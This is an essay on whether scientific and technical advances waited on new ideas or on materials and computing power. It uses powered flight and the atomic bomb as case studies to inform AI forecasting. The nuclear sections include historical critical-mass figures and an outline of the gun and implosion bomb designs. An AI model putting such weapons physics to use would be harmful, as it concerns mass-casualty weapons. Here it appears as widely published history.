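# Insight-limited and ingredient-limited progress in the history of science and AI

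## What it means for progress to wait on an idea or on ingredients

Progress in science and technology sometimes waits on an idea that nobody has had yet. The flying shuttle, a device that let a single weaver send thread across a wide loom, appeared in 1733. According to a list of late inventions on The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford's site on the history of technology, the historian Anton Howes found no technological, economic, legal or social barrier to inventing it earlier. In other cases people have the idea but lack the means to carry it out. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, but Crawford thinks nobody could have built it with the technology of the day.

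The economist Alex Tabarrok sorts inventions in a similar way in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). Babbage's engine and Leonardo's helicopter were ahead of their time. The telephone and calculus were of their time, and more than one person arrived at each. The stethoscope and general anaesthesia were behind their time, since someone could have invented them much earlier.

The difference matters for forecasting AI. If AI has enough computing power and data and lacks only one idea, somebody could have that idea next month, and abilities could jump with little warning. If AI is short of computing power or data, companies have to build and pay for more, which takes years and leaves a record, so trends should show roughly what is coming. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected historical cases of sudden progress with this in mind. Its *Discontinuous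 progress investigation* (2015) argues that advanced AI that arrives in a large jump is more likely to come sooner than predicted, to shift power and to be dangerous. Extrapolating present trends would also be less useful than finding ways to prepare for a jump or get a warning. Forecasters still disagree about how likely such a jump is.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers instead of on rules a programmer wrote. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The examples make up the dataset, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for comparing systems. Algorithmic progress means using better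 methods to reach the same performance with less training compute.

### The counterfactual test

An insight is a new idea that people can write down and pass on, such as a principle, a method or a recipe. Ingredients are the materials, data, computing power, tools, money and trained people that must be built up over time. To test which of the two an advance was waiting for, we can ask whether it would have happened sooner in each of two imagined cases. In the first, capable people receive a written account of the idea ten years before the advance happened, and everything else stays the same. In the second, the ingredients are available ten years early, but nobody knows any more about what to do with them.

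Progress is insight-limited if the ingredients were already there and people would have made it sooner had they known the idea. It is ingredient-limited if knowing the idea earlier would not have sped it up, because the ingredients were missing.

Many advances need both an idea and ingredients. If a new method depends on a new material, and nobody would have known what to do with the material without the method, then supplying only one of them early would not have brought the advance forward. Sometimes either one is enough. In AI, a better method can make up for less computing power, and vice versa, so supplying either early might have produced the same result sooner. People also often get an idea by working with a new instrument or material, so supplying ingredients early may produce the idea a few years later.

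The answer can also change over time, as Crawford's essay *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”* shows with the electronic computer. ENIAC, which J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly completed at the University of Pennsylvania in 1945, multiplied over 2,000 times faster than the Harvard Mark I, an earlier machine that used magnetic relays. Its speed came from vacuum tubes, and the vacuum tube amplifier dates from 1907. Engineers with ENIAC's plans could not have built it in 1900 but might have in 1935. Crawford suspects that after 1907 a key insight may have been all that was missing, but he isn't sure, because ENIAC used over 17,000 tubes and early ones may have been too unreliable. So the computer was ingredient-limited at least until 1907 and perhaps insight-limited for some of the time after that.

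What counts as the result matters just as much. Others had made light bulbs before Thomas Edison's laboratory did, but those bulbs used expensive platinum filaments or burned out quickly. The first bulb that glowed came earlier than the first practical one, and the two may have waited on different things. Crawford counts only the practical version as an invention. That is reasonable for economic history, but it tends to make ingredients look like the limit, since cost and reliability usually depend on materials and manufacturing.

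Claims that something could have come much earlier deserve particular suspicion because a missing ingredient is easy to overlook. Crawford once described the draisine, the forerunner of the bicycle, as a machine of wood and iron, both ancient materials. Nick Szabo then pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology that may have been essential for reducing friction. Navies did not signal between ships with flags until the late 1700s, although the method seems to require only an idea. Howes attributes the delay to sailors needing telescopes on board to make out the flags at a distance.

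### Signs of what was missing

Nobody can rerun history, so the test has to rest on indirect evidence, such as the lag between the idea, the ingredients and the result. If a result came soon after some material or machine became available, people had probably been waiting for that ingredient. If people who badly wanted the result had the ingredients for decades without achieving it, a missing idea is the better explanation.

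To judge whether an invention came late, we need to know how long inventions normally take. In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, Crawford argues that inventors need time to get interested, find money, and try things that fail, so delays of several decades in the 18th and 19th centuries don't surprise him. More than fifty years separate Thomas Newcomen's steam engine from James Watt's, and more than a decade passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and its development into a drug. A long gap is better evidence of a missing idea when the benefit was large and obvious, as with the cotton gin, than when the invention was a convenience like the wheeled suitcase. Crawford says he can't immediately think of a gap that his model fails to explain. But as one reader replied, a model that includes social and cultural restrictions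 among its causes can explain any delay.

How fast others follow is often better evidence, because it comes close to running the first half of the test. Once a result is public, rivals have the idea. If they match it within weeks using equipment they already own, the ingredients were widespread and the idea was scarce. If they know what to do but still need years and a lot of money, they are short of ingredients. This evidence is harder to interpret when the method is secret, since a slow rival may not know how the result was achieved.

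In a multiple discovery, several people find the same result independently at about the same time. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) wrote that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. When several people succeed at once after a long quiet period, something they had in common has probably just changed, and it is often an ingredient.

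How reliable this sign is depends on the kind of discovery. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews attempts to count independent discoveries and finds them uncommon. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on, which Clancy takes to imply a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where a shared databank records nearly every protein model, the share of proteins with independent discoveries is 2.9%. If the chance that someone else publishes a given idea stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody does so within twenty years. But more people work on problems whose importance they can see beforehand. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within twenty years falls to 12%. The absence of a co-discoverer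 therefore means little for an obscure result but much more for one that many groups were chasing.

Discovery looks less fragile and more inevitable when the standard for what counts as the same discovery is looser. The legal scholar Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writes that two or more teams invented almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time, sometimes because a material had become available or cheaper. A reply on the patent-law site IPWatchdog, *A Critique of Mark Lemley's “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011), disputes this, reporting that none of the examples it examined was near-simultaneous. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, use a looser standard. They group papers as multiples when each displaces the same earlier work in later citations, which puts Alonzo Church and Alan Turing together for their separate reworkings of Kurt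 Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

Finally, the two kinds of progress should follow different paths afterwards. An idea that arrives when ingredients are plentiful should set off a burst of improvement, which slows once people have used up the existing stock. Progress that depends on ingredients should advance roughly as fast as they accumulate. But a burst alone does not prove that an idea was missing. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes how the land speed record made no significant progress from 1939 until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke it and two years of extremely rapid gains followed. Car builders had long known that a stronger engine makes a faster car, but they had lacked jet engines, which engineers developed for aircraft during the Second World War and which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958.

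### Measuring a jump

Words like "breakthrough" are too vague for comparing a bridge with a computer program. AI Impacts instead measures a discontinuity, a jump above the past trend, in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation with a made-up series. The last record, five years ago, stood at 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new development reaches 800. The gain is 200 units, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since 5 years have actually passed, the discontinuity is 95 years:

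(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher also judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend, because a surprising point in sparse or noisy data may only mean that nobody knew the trend well.

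Because elapsed time is subtracted, a field's catch-up to its old trend line after stalling for lack of an idea does not count as a jump, however dramatic it felt at the time. Suppose the record had stood at 600 for a century before someone reached 800. That would be 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in 100 years, so the discontinuity would be zero.

The result also depends on the shape assumed for the past trend. Researchers at AI Impacts normally choose between a straight line and steady percentage growth, and reconsider the choice at each new point. The choice makes a modest difference in the made-up series. If 2 units a year on 600 is treated as growth of a third of a percent a year, the jump to 800 represents about 86 years of progress and a discontinuity of about 81 years. The choice can matter far more in real series. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of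 its time in size assuming steady percentage growth, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising.

The size of a jump also depends on what is measured. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, one could measure the cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of injured workers. AI Impacts estimates a discontinuity of 10 to 25 years in pounds of cotton per person per day, but doubts that the gin caused a large discontinuity in cost. A discontinuity measures only the size of a jump, so other evidence is needed to tell whether Whitney's contemporaries had lacked an idea.

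### Overhangs and thresholds

An insight can produce a large jump only if there are ingredients for it to use. An overhang is a stock of existing ingredients that a new idea could put to use at once. The programmer Steve Newman gives an example in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). The World Wide Web spread quickly in the 1990s because homes and offices already had computers, many with modems, and telephone cables already circled the world. Newman sees the same pattern in AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text already existed in digital form.

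Writers on AI often use "overhang" more narrowly. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, it means that enough computers to run many powerful AI systems exist before anyone has written the software, so a great many such systems could exist soon after the first. If the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful systems would be rare at first.

A threshold effect is a jump on one measure that occurs when steady progress on another crosses some minimum. It can look just like the arrival of an insight, even though there is no new idea at that moment. For example, suppose a program must get fifty steps right in a row to finish a task, and its chance of success at each step is independent of the others. At 90% per step it finishes about one attempt in 200, at 95% about one in 13, and at 99% about three in five. Measured by finished tasks, a useless program has become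 useful, but its success rate per step has risen by only nine percentage points. To tell a threshold effect from a new idea, one has to find the underlying measure and check whether it stayed on its old trend.

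## Powered flight, 1896–1919

Two teams tried to fly a powered aeroplane with a pilot aboard in December 1903, nine days apart. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a much stronger engine and far more money, but his machine fell into the Potomac River. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who had a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, flew four times in one morning on a beach in North Carolina. On that comparison alone, powered flight was insight-limited. But light petrol engines were only a few years old in 1903, so it may have been ingredient-limited as well.

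### Langley's engine

Langley had good reason to expect success. In May 1896 his Aerodrome No. 5, an unpiloted, engine-driven model, flew about 3,300 feet in 90 seconds and landed gently in the river, according to Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*. The War Department granted him $50,000 for a machine that could carry a person, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*. Much of the effort went into its engine. Langley's assistant Charles Manly started from a design by Stephen Balzer that produced 6–8 horsepower. Manly's rebuilt version produced about 18 horsepower by March 1901 and 52 by March 1903, at a weight of 120 pounds, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly*.

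Langley's team launched the full-sized Aerodrome from a catapult on a houseboat on 7 October and 8 December 1903, with Manly aboard, and it crashed both times. Langley blamed the launching gear. The National Air and Space Museum, in its account in shu-aero's *Langley Aerodrome A*, agrees only in small part. It says Langley made a grave error in simply enlarging his models, because their aerodynamics, structure and control system did not suit a full-sized aircraft. Glenn Curtiss got the Aerodrome into the air in 1914, but all-aero's *Langley Aerodrome A* attributes this to important changes he made to the design.

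The crashes show that an excellent engine was not enough. They are weaker evidence that Langley specifically lacked a way to control the aircraft, because it failed at launch, before Manly could steer it.

### Control, lift and the propeller

The Wrights started with balancing and steering. In a 1901 essay collected in Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wilbur divided the problem of flight into wings, power, and balancing and steering, and considered the first two largely solved. Hiram Maxim's 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground in the early 1890s but failed because its operators could not balance it.

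An aircraft can rotate in three ways: its nose can tip up or down (pitch), one wing can drop below the other (roll), and its nose can swing left or right (yaw). Most earlier designers wanted a machine that would right itself, for example because its wings were set in a shallow V. The Wrights thought that this worked only in calm air and that it made the machine rock from side to side. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, who died in a crash in 1896, had balanced by shifting his body. But a pilot's weight stays the same, while the forces that upset a glider grow with the size of its wings and the speed of the wind.

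The Wrights instead gave the pilot surfaces that used the wind to restore balance. A movable surface in front controlled pitch. To control roll, the pilot twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and gained lift. In 1901 the brothers were surprised to find that the steeper wing sometimes dropped. The steeper angle also increased air resistance, which slowed the wing so much that it lost more lift than the angle added. A fixed vertical fin at the back made the problem worse. The Wrights solved it with a vertical rudder that controlled yaw and moved as the wings twisted. The machine still sometimes rolled over in turns, and they did not fully fix this until September 1905.

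Three-axis control came through a series of discoveries, several of which the Wrights made in the air. Lilienthal had glided for only about five hours in five years, while the Wrights made nearly 1,000 glides in two months of 1902.

They also had to sort out the numbers. Designers of the time calculated lift, in pounds, by multiplying four things: a pressure constant k, the wing area in square feet, the square of the wind speed in miles per hour, and a coefficient for the wing's shape and angle. The accepted value of k, the Smeaton coefficient, was 0.005. The 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing, and Lilienthal's table gave a coefficient of 0.545 at an angle of three degrees. In a 17 mph wind, it should have lifted

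0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds

which was just enough for the glider and its pilot, at 240 pounds together. In fact the wings produced about a third of that and could not hold up even the empty 100-pound glider.

The brothers concluded from their own flight data that k was nearer 0.0033. NASA gives the modern value as 0.00326. Using 0.0033 cuts the predicted lift to about 160 pounds, which closes roughly half the gap. In the autumn of 1901, the Wrights built a wind tunnel to check the coefficients as well. They measured the lift of small metal wings on a balance inside it, recording nearly 50 shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees.

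Accounts differ on what the Wright brothers' wind tunnel showed. Orville Wright (1914), in *How I Learned to Fly*, recalled that Lilienthal's figures were unreliable. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission concludes that Lilienthal's tables were largely right, and that the errors lay in Smeaton's number and an inefficient wing curve. The commission's account is probably more reliable, since Orville's article mixes up which brother flew first.

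The better value of k was not new either. In an October 1901 letter to Octave Chanute, Wilbur Wright noted that the Weather Bureau and another experimenter, Dines, had obtained about the same result. But there were also bad figures, and recognised authorities differed by 50 per cent on this very simple measurement. The tunnel tests took a few months and used scraps of metal, so a determined experimenter could probably have made them years earlier.

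The Wright brothers argued for months over the design of their propeller. They had hoped to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but found that the engineers had only rules of thumb. They decided to treat each blade as a wing moving in a spiral, so that they could predict its thrust from their wing tables. Their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim's or Langley's. With either of those designs, the Wrights would have needed about 16 horsepower to get the thrust they got from 12.

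The Wright brothers flew with a 12-horsepower engine, which had less than a quarter of the power of Charles Manly's engine for Samuel Langley's aircraft. They had asked manufacturers for an engine that produced at least 8 horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds. When no suitable offer came, they designed their own, and their machinist, Charles Taylor, had it running within six weeks. They paid for everything themselves and at first spent only what they could afford as recreation, whereas Hiram Maxim had spent $100,000. On 17 December 1903, their first flight lasted 12 seconds, and their fourth covered 852 feet in 59 seconds.

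### An earlier Wright, or none

If somebody had given Langley the complete plans of the Flyer in 1893, he would still have needed a suitable engine. The engine Balzer built for an aircraft was giving only 6–8 horsepower around 1900. Orville recalled that even in 1903 car makers were having enough trouble with engines of standard sizes, although he added that lighter and more powerful engines than the one he wanted already existed. In a 1904 survey reprinted by Today in Science History, Chanute, a Chicago engineer who advised the Wrights, wrote that petrol motors had steadily become lighter and more efficient. A light steam engine might have served in 1893, since Maxim's had lifted a far heavier machine, but it is hard to know whether one would have worked at the Flyer's size. The plans might well have brought flight forward by a few years, though ten years looks doubtful.

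Langley's experience suggests that if the engines had come ten years earlier without the Wrights' ideas, people would have built more powerful machines that still crashed. The aeroplane needed both the engines and the ideas, which became available within a few years of each other.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo attributes the timing of powered flight mainly to engines. He had guessed that people would learn to fly soon after engines matched bird muscle in power per pound, and the data he then collected on historical engines fitted that guess. He concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade. If engines had kept improving, he argues, much cruder designs would eventually have flown. He uses this as an analogy for AI, with the size and training time of neural networks in place of engine power, and calls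 it weak evidence.

The conclusion should stay weak, because it rests on a single case and Kokotajlo's engine data are incomplete. Many of the steam figures include the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes early engines look somewhat worse than they were. His example of a crude design was a craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity. A low centre of gravity does not steady an aircraft, because the machine swings like a pendulum, and the Wrights had already listed it among the methods that failed. Kokotajlo has since conceded the mistake but stands by the argument. More power would have made lifting easier, but someone would still have had to work out how to steer.

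Wayne Hale (2008), a NASA manager, thinks flight would have come "quite a lot later" without the Wrights, because everyone else was chasing a perfectly stable aircraft. He imagines a delay of twenty years. Many able people had failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Five Smart Men Who Didn't Invent the Airplane* lists Thomas Edison, Alexander Graham Bell, Maxim, Langley and Chanute. In Russia, Yevgeny Fedorov apparently finished a petrol-powered machine with five wings in 1903, but mechanical trouble kept him from testing it. According to the Canadian museum organisation Ingenium, it would never have flown.

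Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian working in Paris, flew only three years after the Wrights. Scientific American describes his work as independent and rejects the claim that the brothers were twenty years ahead. Two successes so close together, after generations of failure, look much like a multiple discovery, and the light engine is the most likely thing the inventors had in common. European inventors may not all have worked entirely independently of the Wrights, however, since Orville recalled that Chanute, while abroad, had mentioned the brothers' plans for powered flight.

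The length of the Wrights' lead also depends on what counts as flying. Santos-Dumont's 1906 flight was comparable to the Wrights' flights of December 1903. But by 1905 the Wrights were flying circles, and one flight that year covered more than six miles, so their lead in controlled flight was longer than three years. Twenty years still seems too long, because once people could get off the ground under power they could practise, which is how the Wrights had found several of the missing pieces. The speed at which rivals caught up is weaker evidence than usual, because the brothers kept their machine out of sight while they looked for buyers.

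### The Atlantic jump of 1919

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, flying a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* gives their speed as 106 knots, or about 122 mph. The flight put the record for how fast a military payload could cross the ocean 351 years ahead of the earlier trend. The record includes any vehicle that could have carried a weapon, so the jump in passenger speed was the same.

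Ships had held the record until then. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years, and by 1909 the fastest averaged about 30 mph, or 26 knots. The bomber beat that by 80 knots. On a straight-line trend, a jump of 351 years implies that ships had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year:

80 ÷ 0.22 − 10 ≈ 350

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) attributes the leap in transatlantic speed to range. No new idea explains it. An aeroplane that could not fly about 1,600 miles without landing could not cross the Atlantic quickly, however fast it flew over land. Crossing in stages hardly helped. A crew that did so a few weeks earlier took more than ten days, although their longest hop covered over half the ocean in about 15 hours.

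The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 mph, the same as the record liner's average in 1909. Grace calculates that if the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a substantial discontinuity. Even this overstates its lead, because it compares a top speed over a few hundred feet with an average over thousands of miles. Measured the same way, the Flyer was probably not ahead at all.

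Over the next sixteen years aeroplanes became about four times as fast, but none of that gain appeared in the Atlantic record until 1919, when they could first fly far enough to cross and it all appeared at once. Range grew far more than speed. The Flyer flew 852 feet in 1903. In 1908 the Wrights were testing a machine for a government contract that required it to carry two men, reach 40 mph and hold enough fuel for 125 miles. By 1919 the best aeroplanes could fly about 1,600 miles, roughly ten thousand times as far as the Flyer.

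The war partly determined the year of the Atlantic crossing. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the flight but suspended it during the fighting, so an aeroplane may have had the range a little earlier. Several crews got ready to fly as soon as peace returned, as one would expect if they had all been waiting for the same ingredients.

If somebody had found a way to make aeroplanes suddenly faster in 1919, airspeed records should have jumped too. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one discontinuity of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump by the British Fairey Delta 2 in 1956. The data come from a Wikipedia list of official records that AI Impacts did not verify, so they may miss some fast flights. Before the Fairey Delta 2, airspeed records rose by an average of 16 mph a year. At that pace, aeroplanes took about six years to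 gain the 80 knots that amounted to centuries of progress for ships.

AI Impacts suggests that the 1919 jump supports a link between discontinuities and fundamental changes in technology, because aeroplanes were a new way to cross the ocean. But the fundamental change had come in 1903, and anyone who followed the range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming. Although the next big jump in the payload record, the Soviet R-7 missile of 1957, was about 500 years ahead of the trend, Grace thinks an observer who compared rocket speeds with aeroplane speeds could plausibly have predicted it too. Rocket speeds were rising faster, and a ballistic missile must reach thousands of knots early in its flight to cross an ocean, because it coasts most of the way.

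## Nuclear fission and the atomic bomb, 1933–1945

Light engines and the Wrights' ideas arrived so close together that it is hard to say how long one would have gone unused without the other. Ideas and ingredients are easier to separate in the case of the atomic bomb, because they came one after another over twelve years. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when nobody knew of an element that could sustain one. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938. The first bombs exploded in 1945, after the United States had spent nearly $2 billion, mostly on factories.

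### An idea with no element to run on

An atom has a small, heavy nucleus made of protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The number of protons determines the element. Barium has 56 and uranium has 92. Isotopes are versions of an element with different numbers of neutrons. Physicists identified the neutron only in 1932. Because neutrons have no charge, nuclei do not repel them, so experimenters could fire them into even the heaviest nuclei.

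In September 1933 Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Germany for England, realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of the two could set off another reaction, and a large enough lump might release enormous energy. According to *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, he suspected that beryllium might be such an element, but he found little support for a research programme. He applied for a patent anyway and kept looking. In 1938 he spent two weeks on experiments with indium, which also failed. As he recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, he then wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. The letter is dated 21 December 1938. Two days earlier the chemist Otto Hahn had written from Berlin to his former colleague Lise Meitner about a result he could not explain.

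### The discovery of fission

Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had been bombarding uranium with neutrons and identifying the products chemically. One behaved like barium, which is far too light to be uranium with a small piece knocked off. Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden, worked out an explanation over Christmas with her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Something like surface tension holds it together, while the charges of its protons push it apart. In uranium these forces nearly balance, so a single neutron can make the drop wobble until it splits. Frisch named the process fission. Each split releases about 200 million electronvolts, nearly a hundred million times as much as burning a molecule of paper, by Nagamiya's (2026) estimate in *The Atomic Bomb*.

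Other laboratories quickly confirmed fission. Stuewer (1985) gives the dates in *Bringing the news of fission to America*. Frisch detected the fragments in Copenhagen on 13 January 1939, as large electrical pulses in a gas-filled detector. Columbia University followed on 25 January, Johns Hopkins and the Carnegie Institution on 28 January, and Berkeley on 31 January. Luis Alvarez of Berkeley had read the news in a newspaper, and he and a colleague saw the pulses the same day he received the details.

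These laboratories already had the equipment, and physicists could have used it years earlier. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had split uranium in 1934, but Fermi thought he had made elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack soon suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. According to Pearson's *On the belated discovery of fission* (2015), Fermi knew of her suggestion but did not follow it up. He also ran an experiment like Frisch's, but the aluminium foil he had wrapped around the uranium to block other radiation stopped the fragments too. Other groups apparently saw the pulses and blamed their electronics. When Strassmann reported signs of barium in 1936, Meitner told him to throw the results away.

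Physicists missed fission because they believed that a neutron could knock nothing heavier than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) out of a nucleus. The theory of the time made an even split of uranium 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely as the ejection of an alpha particle. Replying to Pearson in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, Sime (2015) adds that chemists wrongly expected elements beyond uranium to behave like transition metals. For four years this led Hahn and others to mistake fission fragments for new heavy elements.

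Pearson thinks Frisch's experiment would have been no harder in 1935 than in 1939. If so, the discovery was insight-limited for about four years, though hardly for ten, since the neutron was not discovered until 1932. Noddack had already published the idea of fission, which complicates this account, but physicists lacked a reason to believe it. Niels Bohr supplied part of one in 1936, with a model in which an incoming neutron shares its energy among all the particles in the nucleus.

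### Chain reactions and critical mass

Uranium could serve as Szilard's missing element if each fission released extra neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium for a neutron source. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon at Columbia. Fermi, who had also moved to Columbia and had put the chance of this result at 10 per cent, found them with a different experiment. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published the same result that month. New knowledge, rather than a new material or tool, had led to this multiple discovery.

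Each fission of uranium releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, but many of them escape, or other nuclei absorb them without splitting. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If k is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out. If k is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. Even a tiny difference matters, because it compounds. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, this is how many there are after 10,000 generations:

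k = 0.9994: 1,000 × 0.9994¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5

k = 1.0006: 1,000 × 1.0006¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 403,000

Raising k a little at a time therefore produces a threshold effect, in which every reaction dies out until k passes 1, after which the reaction sustains itself.

One way to raise k is to use a larger lump of uranium, because neutrons appear throughout the lump but escape only through its surface. Doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its volume by eight but its surface area by only four, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the mass at which k reaches 1.

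No amount of ordinary uranium can sustain a chain reaction by itself. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons, and only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which splits readily. Mixing in a light material such as graphite helps by slowing the neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium-235. But a slow neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach a nucleus, so a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would blow itself apart before it had released much more energy than ordinary explosives.

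By early 1940, physicists had good arguments that a bomb was not feasible. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at Birmingham, had published a theory of critical mass in the autumn of 1939. He had not put numbers into it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. The critical mass for ordinary uranium came out in tons. Frisch, by then also in Birmingham, asked what would happen with uranium-235 alone. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), the two men froze when they saw the answer.

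Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated that a fast neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres in pure uranium-235 before hitting a nucleus. They put the critical radius at 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the critical mass is

4/3 × π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 580 grams

which they rounded to 600. Because fast neutrons need no slowing down, the number of neutrons would multiply every few billionths of a second. Much of the energy would come out before the metal could expand. They calculated that a 5-kilogram bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite.

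The true critical mass is 46 kilograms. Most of the error in Frisch and Peierls's estimate came from the fission cross-section, which measures, in units called barns, how large a target a nucleus presents to a neutron. Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, gives their figure as 10 barns, against a modern value of about 1.2. Their figure was also twenty times the value known in 1940, according to *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026). But *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) describes their analysis as fundamentally sound.

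The mistake may have helped the memorandum get attention, but the project did not depend on it. In the summer of 1941, MAUD, the British government committee set up to study the idea, gave 9 kilograms as the most likely critical mass and 43 as a pessimistic figure, and still recommended building a bomb.

### Factories

Frisch and Peierls had also estimated what it would take to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so separating them means exploiting a slight difference in weight. Frisch and Peierls proposed running a uranium gas through tubes with one hot wall and one cold wall, and thought about 100,000 tubes would yield 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, it would take ten days to produce enough for the one-kilogram bomb they had in mind. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, which would have taken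 640 days to produce at the same rate.

Plutonium offered a way around isotope separation. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns in steps into plutonium-239, which also splits readily and which chemists can separate from uranium. Making plutonium in quantity required a reactor with k above 1. Fermi and Szilard first tried uranium in water, which absorbed too many neutrons. In July 1939 Szilard calculated that graphite might work instead. That October the US government made its first grant, $6,000 for uranium and graphite.

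The reactor that Fermi's team started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942 held about 42 tonnes of uranium and 330 tonnes of graphite. According to the Nuclear Museum, its k was 1.0006 and it first ran at half a watt. It worked before the team had finished building it, and Smyth noted in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that this showed the earlier estimates of k had been too low.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had formally begun that August. The historian Alex Wellerstein breaks down its costs to the end of 1945 in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein (2013)):

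| Item | Purpose | Cost (millions of 1945 dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Separating uranium-235 | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials | Raw uranium, graphite and others | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Designing the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | | 70 | 4% |
| Other | Overhead, heavy water plants | 64 | 3% |

Wellerstein estimates that about 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending went on plants to produce uranium-235 and plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

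The dates fit the spending. As late as 1942, chemists had purified only about two millionths of a gram of plutonium. Chadwick writes that Los Alamos did not receive substantial amounts of enriched uranium or plutonium until late 1944 and 1945. The larger plutonium spheres arrived in February or March 1945 and the uranium ones in April. The first test explosion took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. The uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium into another. Los Alamos used this design without a full test because it was well understood and there was no uranium to spare. The explosion equalled about 15,000 tons of TNT, although only about 1.4 per cent of the uranium split.

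The plutonium bomb did need another idea. In April 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors contained an isotope that gives off neutrons by itself. The neutrons would have started the chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb, so Los Alamos switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Implosion took about fifteen months to work out, but Hanford was still producing the plutonium for much of that time, so the switch probably delayed the bomb by a few months at most.

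### A jump of seven thousand years

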